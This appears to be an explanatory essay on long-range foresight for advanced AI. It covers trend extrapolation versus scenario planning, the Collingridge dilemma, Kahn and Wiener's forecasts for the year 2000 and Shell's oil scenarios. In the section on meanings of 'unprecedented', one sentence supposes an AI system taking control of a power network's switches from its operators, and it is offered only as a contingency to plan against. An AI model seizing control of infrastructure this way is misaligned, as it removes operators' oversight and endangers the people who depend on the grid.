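# Foresight for advanced AI: extending observed trends or preparing for the unprecedented over ten years

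## The choice between extending trends and preparing for the unprecedented

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions that have to be made now. Governments, companies and researchers apply it to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time and their expected successors. Anyone using a forecast horizon (the number of years ahead that a forecast or scenario looks) of ten years has to decide early how to balance two approaches. Planners can measure how AI and its effects have grown so far and extend the trend, or they can prepare for developments that nobody has yet observed. Most do some of both, but they disagree about the proportions.

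A company that runs the electricity network in a region where AI data centres have begun to cluster must decide now how much power to provide in ten years' time, because transmission lines and power stations take years to plan and build and then stand for decades. If its records show that the data centres' demand has doubled every three years, the company can use trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured series into the future by assuming a rule for how it continues. The simplest rule here is that the doubling time (how long a growing quantity takes to double) stays the same. If demand today is D and the doubling time is d years, demand after t years will be D × 2^(t/d). With d = 3 and t = 10, that is about ten times today's demand. The company can use this figure to plan construction and seek finance, but it depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A doubling time of two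 years would give a factor of 32 and one of four years a factor of 5.7, and a short run of records may not be enough to show which is right.

A planner who prepares for the unprecedented starts with possibilities that are absent from past records. Developers might learn to train AI systems on a tenth of the electricity. Governments might agree to cap the size of data centres. AI systems might take over much of the work of designing their successors, and demand might then grow faster than any network has ever connected customers. Nobody can put a defensible probability on any of these, so the planner recommends precautions: buying the land for a new line but not building it yet, adding capacity in small steps, and writing contracts that allow the company to cut a data centre's supply in an emergency. The planner also recommends choosing triggers, which are observable events, fixed in advance,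 that set off a review or an action. One trigger might be demand growing by more than half two years in a row. If the old trend continues, the company will have paid for flexibility it did not need.

### Foresight, scenarios and deep uncertainty

Leon Fuerth, who served as national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, spent the decade after 2001 working on how the US government could plan further ahead. In *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, Fuerth and Faber (2012) define foresight as "the disciplined analysis of alternative futures" and distinguish it from forecasting. A forecast, they say, works from a closed set of assumptions and is best suited to things one can count, such as population or employment. Foresight uses forecasts but also involves questioning their assumptions, such as the one behind the factor of ten, that the data centres' demand will go on doubling every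 three years. Fuerth and Faber also want governments to keep point predictions out of policymaking wherever possible. This is hard in practice because the network company has to order transformers of a definite size, and choosing that size means relying on a point prediction.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually written as part of a set and without a probability attached. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, describe scenario writing as a method that aims at plausibility because its users think prediction is impossible. They borrow a division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given target?), and favour explorative scenarios for assessing the effects of AI. They asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union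 to write stories of about 300 words on the harm that generative AI might do to the news five years into the future, and told them to be creative, specific, believable and plausible.

A story can be all of these and never come true, and readers have no agreed way to score plausibility as they would a probability. Planners therefore get more from a set of scenarios than from any single one. They often build the set around critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course nobody knows. They can then stress test a policy by checking how it performs in each scenario. A robust policy performs acceptably in many futures, even if it is best in none.

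The case for going to this trouble rests on deep uncertainty, which exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or even on which outcomes are possible. The network company cannot know how cold a given January will be, but it can use decades of weather records to estimate the probabilities and size its reserves. It has no comparable basis for assigning probabilities with AI, so any calculation that requires them will only reflect its user's assumptions.

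### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People who call a development unprecedented may mean any of three things, and each calls for different preparation.

A familiar trend can reach unprecedented values. If the region's data centres grow tenfold on schedule, the company will carry loads larger than any in its history, as the extrapolation predicted. It is uncertain whether the network will behave the same way at those loads as it did at lower ones. It may cope with three doublings, then run short of cooling water or fail to keep voltage stable at the fourth.

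A change in the trend's rate does more damage to a plan. Suppose demand doubles every three years for four years and every eighteen months after that. By the tenth year it is about 40 times its starting level, compared with ten times at the old rate. Studying the old series would not have revealed the break, but the company can see it fairly soon afterwards. Eighteen months after the break, demand has doubled, whereas at the old rate it would have risen 41 per cent. Watching the series, with a set trigger for action, therefore gives the company a good deal of protection, provided it can still act in the time left.

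Some kinds of event have no data series. No network company has a record of a treaty that shuts a whole continent's AI data centres within a week, or of an AI system that takes control of the switches from their operators. Planners have no trend to extend and no rate to watch, but they can describe the event, ask what it would do to each plan they are considering, and prefer the plans that survive it. They can also find related cases if they search more widely. Sanctions have closed industries at short notice, and intruders have broken into control rooms. These cases offer some guidance on how a network fails, though not on how likely the new event is.

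### Two ways to be wrong

Planners who rely on past data can miss a break from the pattern. In 2011, reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant failed after an earthquake and tsunami. Engineers had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency diesel generators before construction began, and Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, count both choices among the causes of the accident's severity. The tsunami exceeded the conditions the plant was designed for. Trends can also mislead even when each one is correct. Fuerth and Faber recall that before the Arab uprisings of 2011, officials knew about the large young population, the unemployment and the rising commodity prices, but no part of the US government was responsible for considering what would happen when they converged.

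Fuerth and Faber conclude from these cases and others, including Hurricane Katrina and the 2008 financial crisis, that most calamities give warning and that complete surprises are very rare. Their list supports a weaker conclusion, because they chose disasters and then looked back for signs, which doesn't show how often similar signs appeared and no disaster followed. An office that acted on every faint signal would spend most of its time on events that never happen.

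Preparing for what nobody has seen can waste money, as when a company's land lies empty for twenty years. It can also lock in the wrong rules. For example, legislators who expect all dangerous AI to come from enormous installations might license data centres by the electricity they draw. If developers then learned to build equally capable systems on a tenth of the power, the law would burden harmless sites and miss dangerous ones. By then, an agency would have staff administering the law, and the licensed firms would have reason to defend it.

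Nuclear power is the example of misplaced fear that people cite most readily, and the *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the death tolls. In the 1970s, critics saw reactors as the model of an unmanageable risk. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 has a projected death toll of zero. Projected radiation deaths from Fukushima also round to zero, though the evacuation led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and some 4,000 more are projected to die of cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. The article credits much of nuclear power's safety record to precautions by engineers and regulators, such as several independent layers of safety, trained operators and close monitoring of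 a small number of plants. Effective precautions and groundless fears can both leave a record of few deaths, so the record alone cannot show whether the precautions were excessive.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Waiting for better evidence often fails as a way to avoid both errors, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observes that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, he writes, "control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have invested and people have arranged their lives around the product, so both will resist a change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and writers on AI policy call a version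 of it the evidence dilemma. The network company is in the early stage now, while it can still choose where the lines will run.

The pacing problem is the simpler complaint that law changes more slowly than technology. *Planetary Security and Anticipatory Governance* (2017), a policy brief from Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, describes technological innovation as driving social change beyond governments' capacity to adapt. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), from the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. However, a parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem but would still face the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, since it would not know which law to pass.

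*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Regulators usually start late. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up, and the article describes this pattern as common wherever people understand how the harm comes about. A new technology may cause harm in familiar ways, through the energy it uses, the fumes it gives off and the waste it leaves. The article counts catching up as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.

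The same article lists risks that have proved hard to manage, including harms that work through a newly identified mechanism, harms that depend mostly on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. By these criteria, the network company has the easier job, because it knows how data centres strain a grid and the only thing it doesn't know is by how much. An agency that has to regulate what AI systems do, across every trade that adopts them, faces at least two of these three difficulties.

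Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. A system of many small units is easier to adjust than one that depends on a few very large and specialised ones, which resembles the earlier advice to the network company to add capacity in small steps. He also thought people could avoid some big mistakes by studying similar decisions before they knew much about the technology at hand. None of this requires a prediction, but the company gives up the money it would have saved by building one big plant of the right size at the right time.

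### Two senses of anticipatory governance

Proposals to use foresight inside institutions are called anticipatory governance, a term that has two main senses with separate origins.

Fuerth and Faber treat foresight as a reform of how the executive branch of the US government plans. They propose three additions to the White House: a system that feeds foresight into policy decisions, networks that let departments plan and budget together for a shared mission, and feedback that compares a policy's effects with what its makers expected. One of their tools is the "future contingency of interest", a hypothetical but plausible event that analysts describe in the present tense without assuming when or in what form it will come. They chose measures that a president could adopt without new legislation and at little cost, and tried them out with serving officials in workshops at the National Defense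 University in 2011. Many former cabinet members and security advisers endorsed the general direction, which is good evidence that experienced people thought the reforms workable, but not that governments which adopt them decide better. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, ranks Finland's foresight system among the most advanced in the world, yet when it assessed the Finnish government in 2021 and 2022 it found considerable gaps in the government's capacity to anticipate.

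The political scientist David Guston uses the term "anticipatory governance" for a programme to steer research, which he and his colleagues developed for nanotechnology at Arizona State University. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a capacity extended throughout society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". A widely cited later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, keeps that definition. The capacity has three main parts: foresight, engagement with the public, and integration, meaning social and natural scientists working together in the laboratory. Guston insists that anticipating is different from predicting, and derives "anticipate" from the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand.

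For the power network, Fuerth's version would change how an energy ministry plans, adding regular reviews of whether demand was following the forecast. Guston's would start much earlier and outside the ministry, with the engineers who design AI chips and the citizens who will live beside the data centres, hoping to influence how much power the next generation of chips needs. Later writers have blended the two. Verma and Williams, who want an observatory for AI in the nuclear industry, draw on science studies, public administration and environmental policy. Ramos (2015), in *Anticipatory Governance*, traces other traditions that join foresight to government, from technological forecasting to crowd-sourced exercises. All of them aim to build foresight into institutions so that they can act on a technology while they can still steer it.

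### Which methods governments use

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) counts the foresight methods used in national AI strategies. Expert panels appeared in 80 per cent of the strategies, horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change) in 65 per cent, scenarios in 55 per cent, technology roadmaps in 45 per cent and trend extrapolation in only 40 per cent. Workshops with members of the public or interested groups appeared in 35 per cent, Delphi studies (repeated rounds of anonymous expert questionnaires) in 25 per cent and cross-impact analysis, which examines how possible events would affect one another, in 20 per cent. These shares add up to 365 per cent, so the average strategy combined between three and four methods.

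The figures deserve only moderate trust. They come from a preprint with a small sample. Azin and Zandhessami give its size as "15-20" strategies but list 20. If 20 is right, 65 per cent means 13 strategies and 40 per cent means eight. They also selected the countries for variety, so the shares do not carry over to the more than 60 countries that have published a strategy. A more serious problem is that the coders recorded a method if a document named it or if they judged that the document used it without naming it, so a passing remark about a growing market could count as trend extrapolation.

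Two people coded every document separately. Their agreement on which components were present was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when coders always agree. That is respectable, but the score covers objectives and policy instruments as well as foresight methods, and two coders can agree on a reading that is too generous. The dates matter most for anyone planning now, because every strategy Azin and Zandhessami list appeared before the release of ChatGPT and all the general-purpose systems that governments now have to plan for. They describe their sample as running from 2017 to 2025, but the listed strategies date from March 2017 to September 2021.

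## Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for the year 2000 and the record of long-range technology forecasting

In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences formed a Commission on the Year 2000 and asked one of its thirty members, Herman Kahn, to compile a baseline of likely developments for the others to use in discussing policy. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, and had co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. He and Anthony Wiener turned five years of the institute's studies into the book *The Year 2000* (1967). One of Kahn's biographers called it the most important single work in futurology, and planners at the oil company Shell later adapted Kahn's scenarios to their own business. Readers can now compare the book's forecasts with what happened.

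The commission's members already distrusted simple extrapolation. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the academy's journal *Daedalus*, the chairman, sociologist Daniel Bell, said that he and his colleagues on a French project had come to trust it only for the barest baseline. Another member, Roger Revelle, cited a planning body's 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people in 1990, but the country already had 190 million in 1965. Revelle said the study's organiser had warned that his figure assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s would last, but everybody accepted the number and ignored the warning.

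### One trend, one projection and eight variations

Kahn and Wiener started from what they called the "basic, long-term, multifold trend" of Western society. Its thirteen elements included the accumulation of scientific knowledge, population growth, urbanisation, literacy, a growing capability for mass destruction and an increasing tempo of change. They traced most of these back for centuries and thought them very likely to continue until 2000, though some might level off after that. Only some of the elements, such as population and literacy, rest on measured series. Nobody has a series for the first element on the list, the spread of a more worldly and pragmatic culture.

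Kahn and Wiener built a "surprise-free" projection from these trends. It resembled an economist's naive projection, which assumes that present tendencies continue, but they adjusted it where evidence and theory gave reason to expect change. A naive projection gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, and theirs gave 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the adjustment removed most of the error.

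They did less well with economic growth. They thought the gross national product of the United States, $692 billion in 1965, might reach nearly $4,000 billion by 2000 or stay below $1,500 billion, both in 1965 dollars. That range implies annual growth of between a little over 2 per cent and about 5 per cent, and their best estimate was close to the top. Growth averaged a little over 3 per cent, which was within their range, but the economy of 2000 was far smaller than they expected.

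Kahn and Wiener wrote that the surprise-free projection might be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have a probability well under one in a hundred. They also tested the idea on history by considering a surprise-free projection made in 1900, which would have described a world under Western domination, with parliamentary government and a general faith in progress. The next 33 years brought the First World War, the fall of five major dynasties, the Soviet Union and the Great Depression, and the 33 after that brought another world war, decolonisation and nuclear weapons. They conceded that probably no individual or research group would have predicted most of this.

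In their book, Kahn and Wiener said they would bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would contain fewer big surprises than either of the first two. They added that this optimism might come from having grown too used to their own assumptions. Their projection excluded war, revolution, famine, depression and new mass movements, among other things. It also excluded a China growing at 10 per cent a year, which is close to what China achieved for most of the century's last two decades. Their table of the world's economies in 2000 includes the Soviet Union and East Germany, neither of which existed by then.

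Kahn and Wiener also wrote eight "canonical variations" on their standard world. Two describe a more integrated world, three a more inward-looking one, and three a world in greater disarray. They also differ in, for example, whether the Communist movement is dynamic or eroded. All eight assume that the ten major powers develop roughly as projected, and even the violent ones contain no large central war. The variations therefore change the political arrangements but keep the same set of trends. A government could have tested a policy against all eight without considering how it would fare if the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

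Kahn and Wiener argued that policymakers should prepare for real surprises by building flexibility into systems and programmes, so that they could cope with whatever future arrived. Collingridge later recommended the same remedy for technology. The book presents this as general advice, though, while its projections have tables and figures. Later readers went back to check the projections and the technology forecasts rather than the advice.

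### The hundred innovations and the place of artificial intelligence

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, and this list is the easiest part of their book to check. They considered each innovation important enough to make a significant change by itself. They expected most readers to welcome the first 25, such as new uses of lasers and better weather forecasts. They described the next 25 as controversial because these included new surveillance techniques and cheap weapons of mass destruction. They included the other 50 partly for interest and partly to show how easy it was to fill such a list. These range from home computers and personal pagers ("perhaps even two-way pocket phones") to individual flying platforms, programmed dreams and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

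The book then gave two shorter lists. The first had 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener considered less likely but important, which they described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". The second had ten radical possibilities. They expected none of these by 2000 and thought some might never happen.

Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on their list of 25, so they treated it as a serious possibility, with odds somewhere between one in six and five in six. The list of 100 does not include artificial intelligence under that name. Its closest entry, number 76, is the widespread use of computers for intellectual and professional assistance. The entry covers translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design, and adds that computers might serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". By 2000 computers routinely helped with some of these tasks,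 but the general collaborator reached the public only with the chatbots of the 2020s. Kahn and Wiener foresaw the kind of system fairly well but misjudged its timing by more than twenty years.

### How the forecasts scored

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had the 100 forecasts graded after the deadline by a panel of eight people from industry and universities, who worked in a range of scientific fields. Each member separately rated every forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, 3 meant "Not Yet", and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

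About 45 per cent of the forecasts were judged correct. The highest-rated were cheap, high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasting and the many applications of lasers. The lowest-rated were short- and long-term human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, and infrastructure and transport. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field.

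Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. The technologies behind computing and communication had been steadily gaining capability and falling in cost. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, while lower costs let more people experiment and learn, and their contributions kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for the same combination today. His explanation fits the data, but he developed it afterwards from a single field that had done well, so the same data cannot test it.

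The history of air travel suggests that forecasters need to consider both a trend and the forces behind it. By 1967 passenger aircraft had been getting faster for decades. Kahn and Wiener included giant supersonic jets in their list of innovations, and Bell expected supersonic transport to bring the world closer together. A few supersonic airliners flew, but they were expensive to run, and ordinary airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s. A forecaster who had looked only at top speed would have seen a sustained trend and missed the reason it was about to stop. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns more generally that although extrapolation can work well, forecasters have to examine the forces that drove the trend, because historical data become a much poorer guide when those forces change.

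In *the future is not what it used to be*, the British economist John Kay (1998) reads the list as a lesson about exaggeration. He argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, pharmacology and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. Some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. Kay observes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible by the 1990s, but people did not want them. Kay and Albright agree about where the forecasts failed, and together they suggest that Kahn and Wiener did well where they could extend the measured price and performance of particular components, and badly where they extended a general impression that everything was speeding up.

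Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), later examined the same list in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). He accepted Albright's grades as reasonable and did not score the forecasts again, but he found it hard to say how good a result of 45 per cent was. Nobody in 1967 had polled other experts on the same 100 items, so it is impossible to know which forecasts were daring and which were obvious. Many are also vague. The panel disagreed most about entries such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, and it is hard to imagine a future in which that forecast would have been clearly false.

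Muehlhauser concluded more firmly that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that 90 to 95 of them had good odds, perhaps 65 to 90 per cent each, which would make them less overconfident.

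Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the list of 25. Its odds, even money give or take a factor of five, correspond to probabilities from about 17 to 83 per cent. If those 25 items were less likely than the 100, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the 100 more than 83 per cent. This assumes that they used their odds consistently, which people who write long lists often don't do. However, the version of the list in Daedalus supports Muehlhauser, because Kahn and Wiener introduce the 100 there as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur", though it occurred on time in fewer than half of them.

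### Larger samples

The list in *The Year 2000* came from only two authors. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) gathered forecasts from many sources, including government documents, and tested whether any of nine attributes affected accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons.

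Accuracy in this study included timing, but when forecasts were judged only on whether the predicted event happened at all, methods that draw on experts did better. Fye and colleagues infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which is some evidence against the common belief that technology forecasters are always too optimistic. Forecasts about computers and robotics were again more accurate than the rest, though nothing in the data explained why.

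Quantitative methods may do better partly because people apply them to easier questions. Forecasters can extend a trend only where somebody has recorded it, and a quantity that people have measured for decades may be easier to forecast by any method. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, reduced this problem by testing experts and statistical models on the same six energy technologies. They compared actual costs in 2019 with the ranges experts had forecast in earlier years and the ranges from models that extend the past fall in cost, either over time or with the total amount produced. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer to it.

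Extending the trend worked better than asking experts for these technologies, but both methods mostly underestimated how far costs would fall. Kay found the opposite error in most of the fields on Kahn and Wiener's list. It would therefore be a mistake to scale every technology forecast down because forecasters get carried away, or up because they lack imagination.

### How often trends jump

Scoring old forecasts shows how often people were wrong, but it doesn't directly show how often the trends themselves broke. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, examined nearly forty technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) to address that question. Its researchers define a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past trends. They express its size in years of progress at the earlier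 rate. If the record for a bridge's span had been growing by a metre a year and a new bridge beat it by 51 metres after one year, the jump would be worth about 50 years of progress.

They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. These included the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to far less. By this definition, very large jumps in a measured trend are unusual but far from unknown.

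The figures don't give the odds that a randomly chosen trend will jump, since the researchers included some trends because people had suggested they contained jumps. The size of a jump also depends on the measure. The first nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but they raised the total destructive power of the world's arsenals by a much smaller factor. Two analysts using different measures of AI might therefore disagree about whether progress has jumped or remained steady.

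### What is left after Muehlhauser's objections

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises teach little about forecasts of ten years or more. Many of the forecasts are too imprecise to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer would count. The forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so someone who was right half the time could have been badly overconfident or could have given every item even odds. Few of the exercises included a plan for checking the results, so the participants had little to gain from accuracy. As with Fye's result, differences in accuracy between methods are hard to interpret because nobody assigned the methods to questions at random.

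Open Philanthropy commissioned the team behind Fye's study to assess more than 400 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, and published the underlying data. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd results. In 1978, forecasters predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, which is close by most standards, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because the rate had already reached 55 per cent in 1985. Some of the other forecasts were not about timing at all, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

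The best evidence Muehlhauser could find came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting precise, probabilistic forecasts about politics and economics in the 1980s. Tetlock has written that his experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The average gap between the probabilities the experts gave and the frequency of the events was about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and about 16 points for longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from roughly 16 to 13 per cent. But most of the longer forecasts covered only three to five years, because few of the ten-year ones had come due when Tetlock published these results in 2005.

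The finding that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in *The Year 2000* withstands these objections better than any other. It rests on comparing their stated confidence with how often they were right, so it doesn't depend on how other forecasters did. Re-scoring a dozen vague items in their favour would still leave their accuracy far below 90 per cent. A defender would have to dispute what they meant by "almost certainly".

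The finding that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others also holds up, since Albright's panel and Fye's team both reached it using different sets of forecasts. But neither had a baseline, so the result may show only that computing was easier to forecast, rather than that the forecasters were more skilled. A planner deciding whether to rely on a trend can still use the finding, because it means that computing improved steadily for decades, though not every series connected with computers will necessarily do the same.

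Fye's ranking of methods is much weaker, for the reasons already given. Meng's comparison is more reliable because the models and the experts were forecasting the same costs, but it covers only six technologies in one industry, all with cost records to extend. It gives no guidance on events with no past data to extend, for which planners are most likely to turn to experts.

Fye's data and Tetlock's both show accuracy falling with distance, as one would expect, but none of these studies measured well how quickly it falls between the fifth year and the tenth. Kahn and Wiener thought that the uncertainties in any study looking more than five or ten years ahead were usually too great for a simple chain of prediction and policy. They wrote that the main use of their 33-year study was to provide a context for studies of five to ten years that could influence decisions. The National Research Council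 would judge a forecast in much the same way, by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. *The Year 2000* can't be judged by that test because nobody recorded which decisions it changed.

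## Shell's oil scenarios and the evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions

Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, took up scenarios after its planners stopped believing their own forecasts. In 1965 it had introduced a planning system that covered everything from the oilfield to the petrol station and looked six years ahead. The main insider account of what followed is *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), by Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981. *Scenarios* describes the old system as designed for a world of "more of the same". Demand for oil had always grown faster than the economy, so if Shell built a refinery too early, a year or two of normal growth would fill it.

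A six-year planning horizon was too short for an industry with such long lead times, so Shell commissioned studies of the year 2000 and then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. The studies projected that if demand kept growing, spare production capacity would soon run out and the Middle East would have to supply the difference. The forecast of steady growth therefore depended on the Gulf states pumping so fast that they would run down their only valuable resource. The planners did not believe these governments would agree to act against their own interests.

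Wack, then at Shell's French company, had become interested in Herman Kahn's scenarios. In his first experiment, in 1970, he combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Each of the four resulting scenarios pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted. In 1971 Shell's central planners made another four, including one with slow economic growth and one in which oil-producing governments tripled their tax take. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could do nothing with it. They routinely risked millions on drilling, so Wack did not think the problem was a dislike of uncertainty. Geological theory helped them judge the odds when they drilled, but the scenarios gave them nothing comparable.

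### Separating the predetermined from the uncertain

Wack's remedy was to look for predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

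The planners looked for the equivalent in the oil market by studying the exporting countries one at a time, asking how much oil each had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. In all of the 1971 scenarios, Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so it would gain more from raising prices than output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. Indonesia had a large population and badly needed money, but it lacked the reserves. The planners found no country with both enough oil to meet the forecast demand and a reason to pump it.

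Shell's planners then looked at the importing countries. American oil production had peaked, natural gas production had levelled off in 1972 and nuclear power stations were behind schedule, so imported oil would have to meet most of any growth in American energy use. Japan's demand for oil was rising by about 20 per cent a year. Other fuels could not fill the gap before the 1980s, even with a wartime-style crash programme. By 1973 the planners regarded a sharp price rise as predetermined, but they were still uncertain about its timing, its size and how governments would respond.

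### The scenarios of 1972 and 1973

The planners then turned this analysis into a few consistent stories. In September 1972 they showed top management two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the companies. The three A scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with the problem.

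The B family of scenarios described what would have to happen for managers to go on as before. One needed ten years of low economic growth, which voters were unlikely to tolerate. In another, everyone muddled through, which the planners admitted they could not justify rationally. The last, which they called the "three miracles", first required explorers to find enough oil in every region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each region, so even with only three regions and independent odds, the chance of success in all of them was less than 3 per cent. Second, the producers would have to be happy to exhaust their reserves for the consumers' benefit. Third, there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would be left to cope with one.

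The B scenarios impressed top management, which extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies. It also had the planners warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. Wack and his colleagues then presented both families to the next level of managers and thought they had won over many of them. Within months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack concluded that managers decide by a mental model of how the world works, and that a scenario has no effect unless it changes that model. He also came to think six scenarios had been far too many. In a sequel published later in 1985, Wack recalled telling a well-known futurist that his own set of six was "impenetrable".

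In 1973 the planners therefore dropped the B family and built the disruption into their standard projection. They told the exploration and production managers that Shell was about to lose most of its concessions, and the refining and marketing managers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. For managers who still hoped for a delay, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Five years was roughly the time needed to bring a new facility into service, and fifteen the time needed to pay it off. Managers could use these scenarios to estimate how much they would regret preparing too early.

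### What the planners foresaw

After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut output and embargoed countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil rose fourfold. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira compared earlier forecasts with what happened in an article for Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*. Most Western officials and companies had expected a price of $3 to $4.50 a barrel by 1985, in 1971 dollars. After the decade's second oil shock, the average price was about $10 in the same dollars. Shell's planners had expected about $5 by 1975 and $7 or $8 by 1985. They were right that the price would jump, but Madureira writes that nobody came close to guessing how far. The planners also failed to foresee how much inflation and recession would follow.

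Part of an event that people called unprecedented could therefore be worked out from facts already available. Libya had cut its output from 3.7 to 2.9 million barrels a day within five months in 1970, and Kuwait had capped production after a public row about its reserves. But Egypt and Saudi Arabia planned in secret, and hardly anyone outside the Saudi oil company knew that pressure was falling in its fields.

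Historians and economists still dispute what caused the price rise, and how much credit the planners deserve depends partly on the answer. Some attribute the rise mainly to the aims of Egypt's and Saudi Arabia's rulers, which Shell had not analysed in any depth. Others argue that the market was already so tight that prices had to rise, and note that an Arab embargo in 1967 had failed when there was oil to spare. A third group emphasises that producing states were taking ownership of their oil and so had a reason to conserve it. Wack's reasoning fits the second and third explanations well.

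James Akins, who directed fuels and energy at the US State Department, reached much the same forecast as Shell's planners, with similar prices, without using scenarios. He spoke fluent Arabic, knew the region's governments and based his forecast on recent history. Madureira credits both Akins and Shell's planners with combining economics, politics and business. At the CIA, which missed the signs, separate offices handled each discipline and had little to do with one another.

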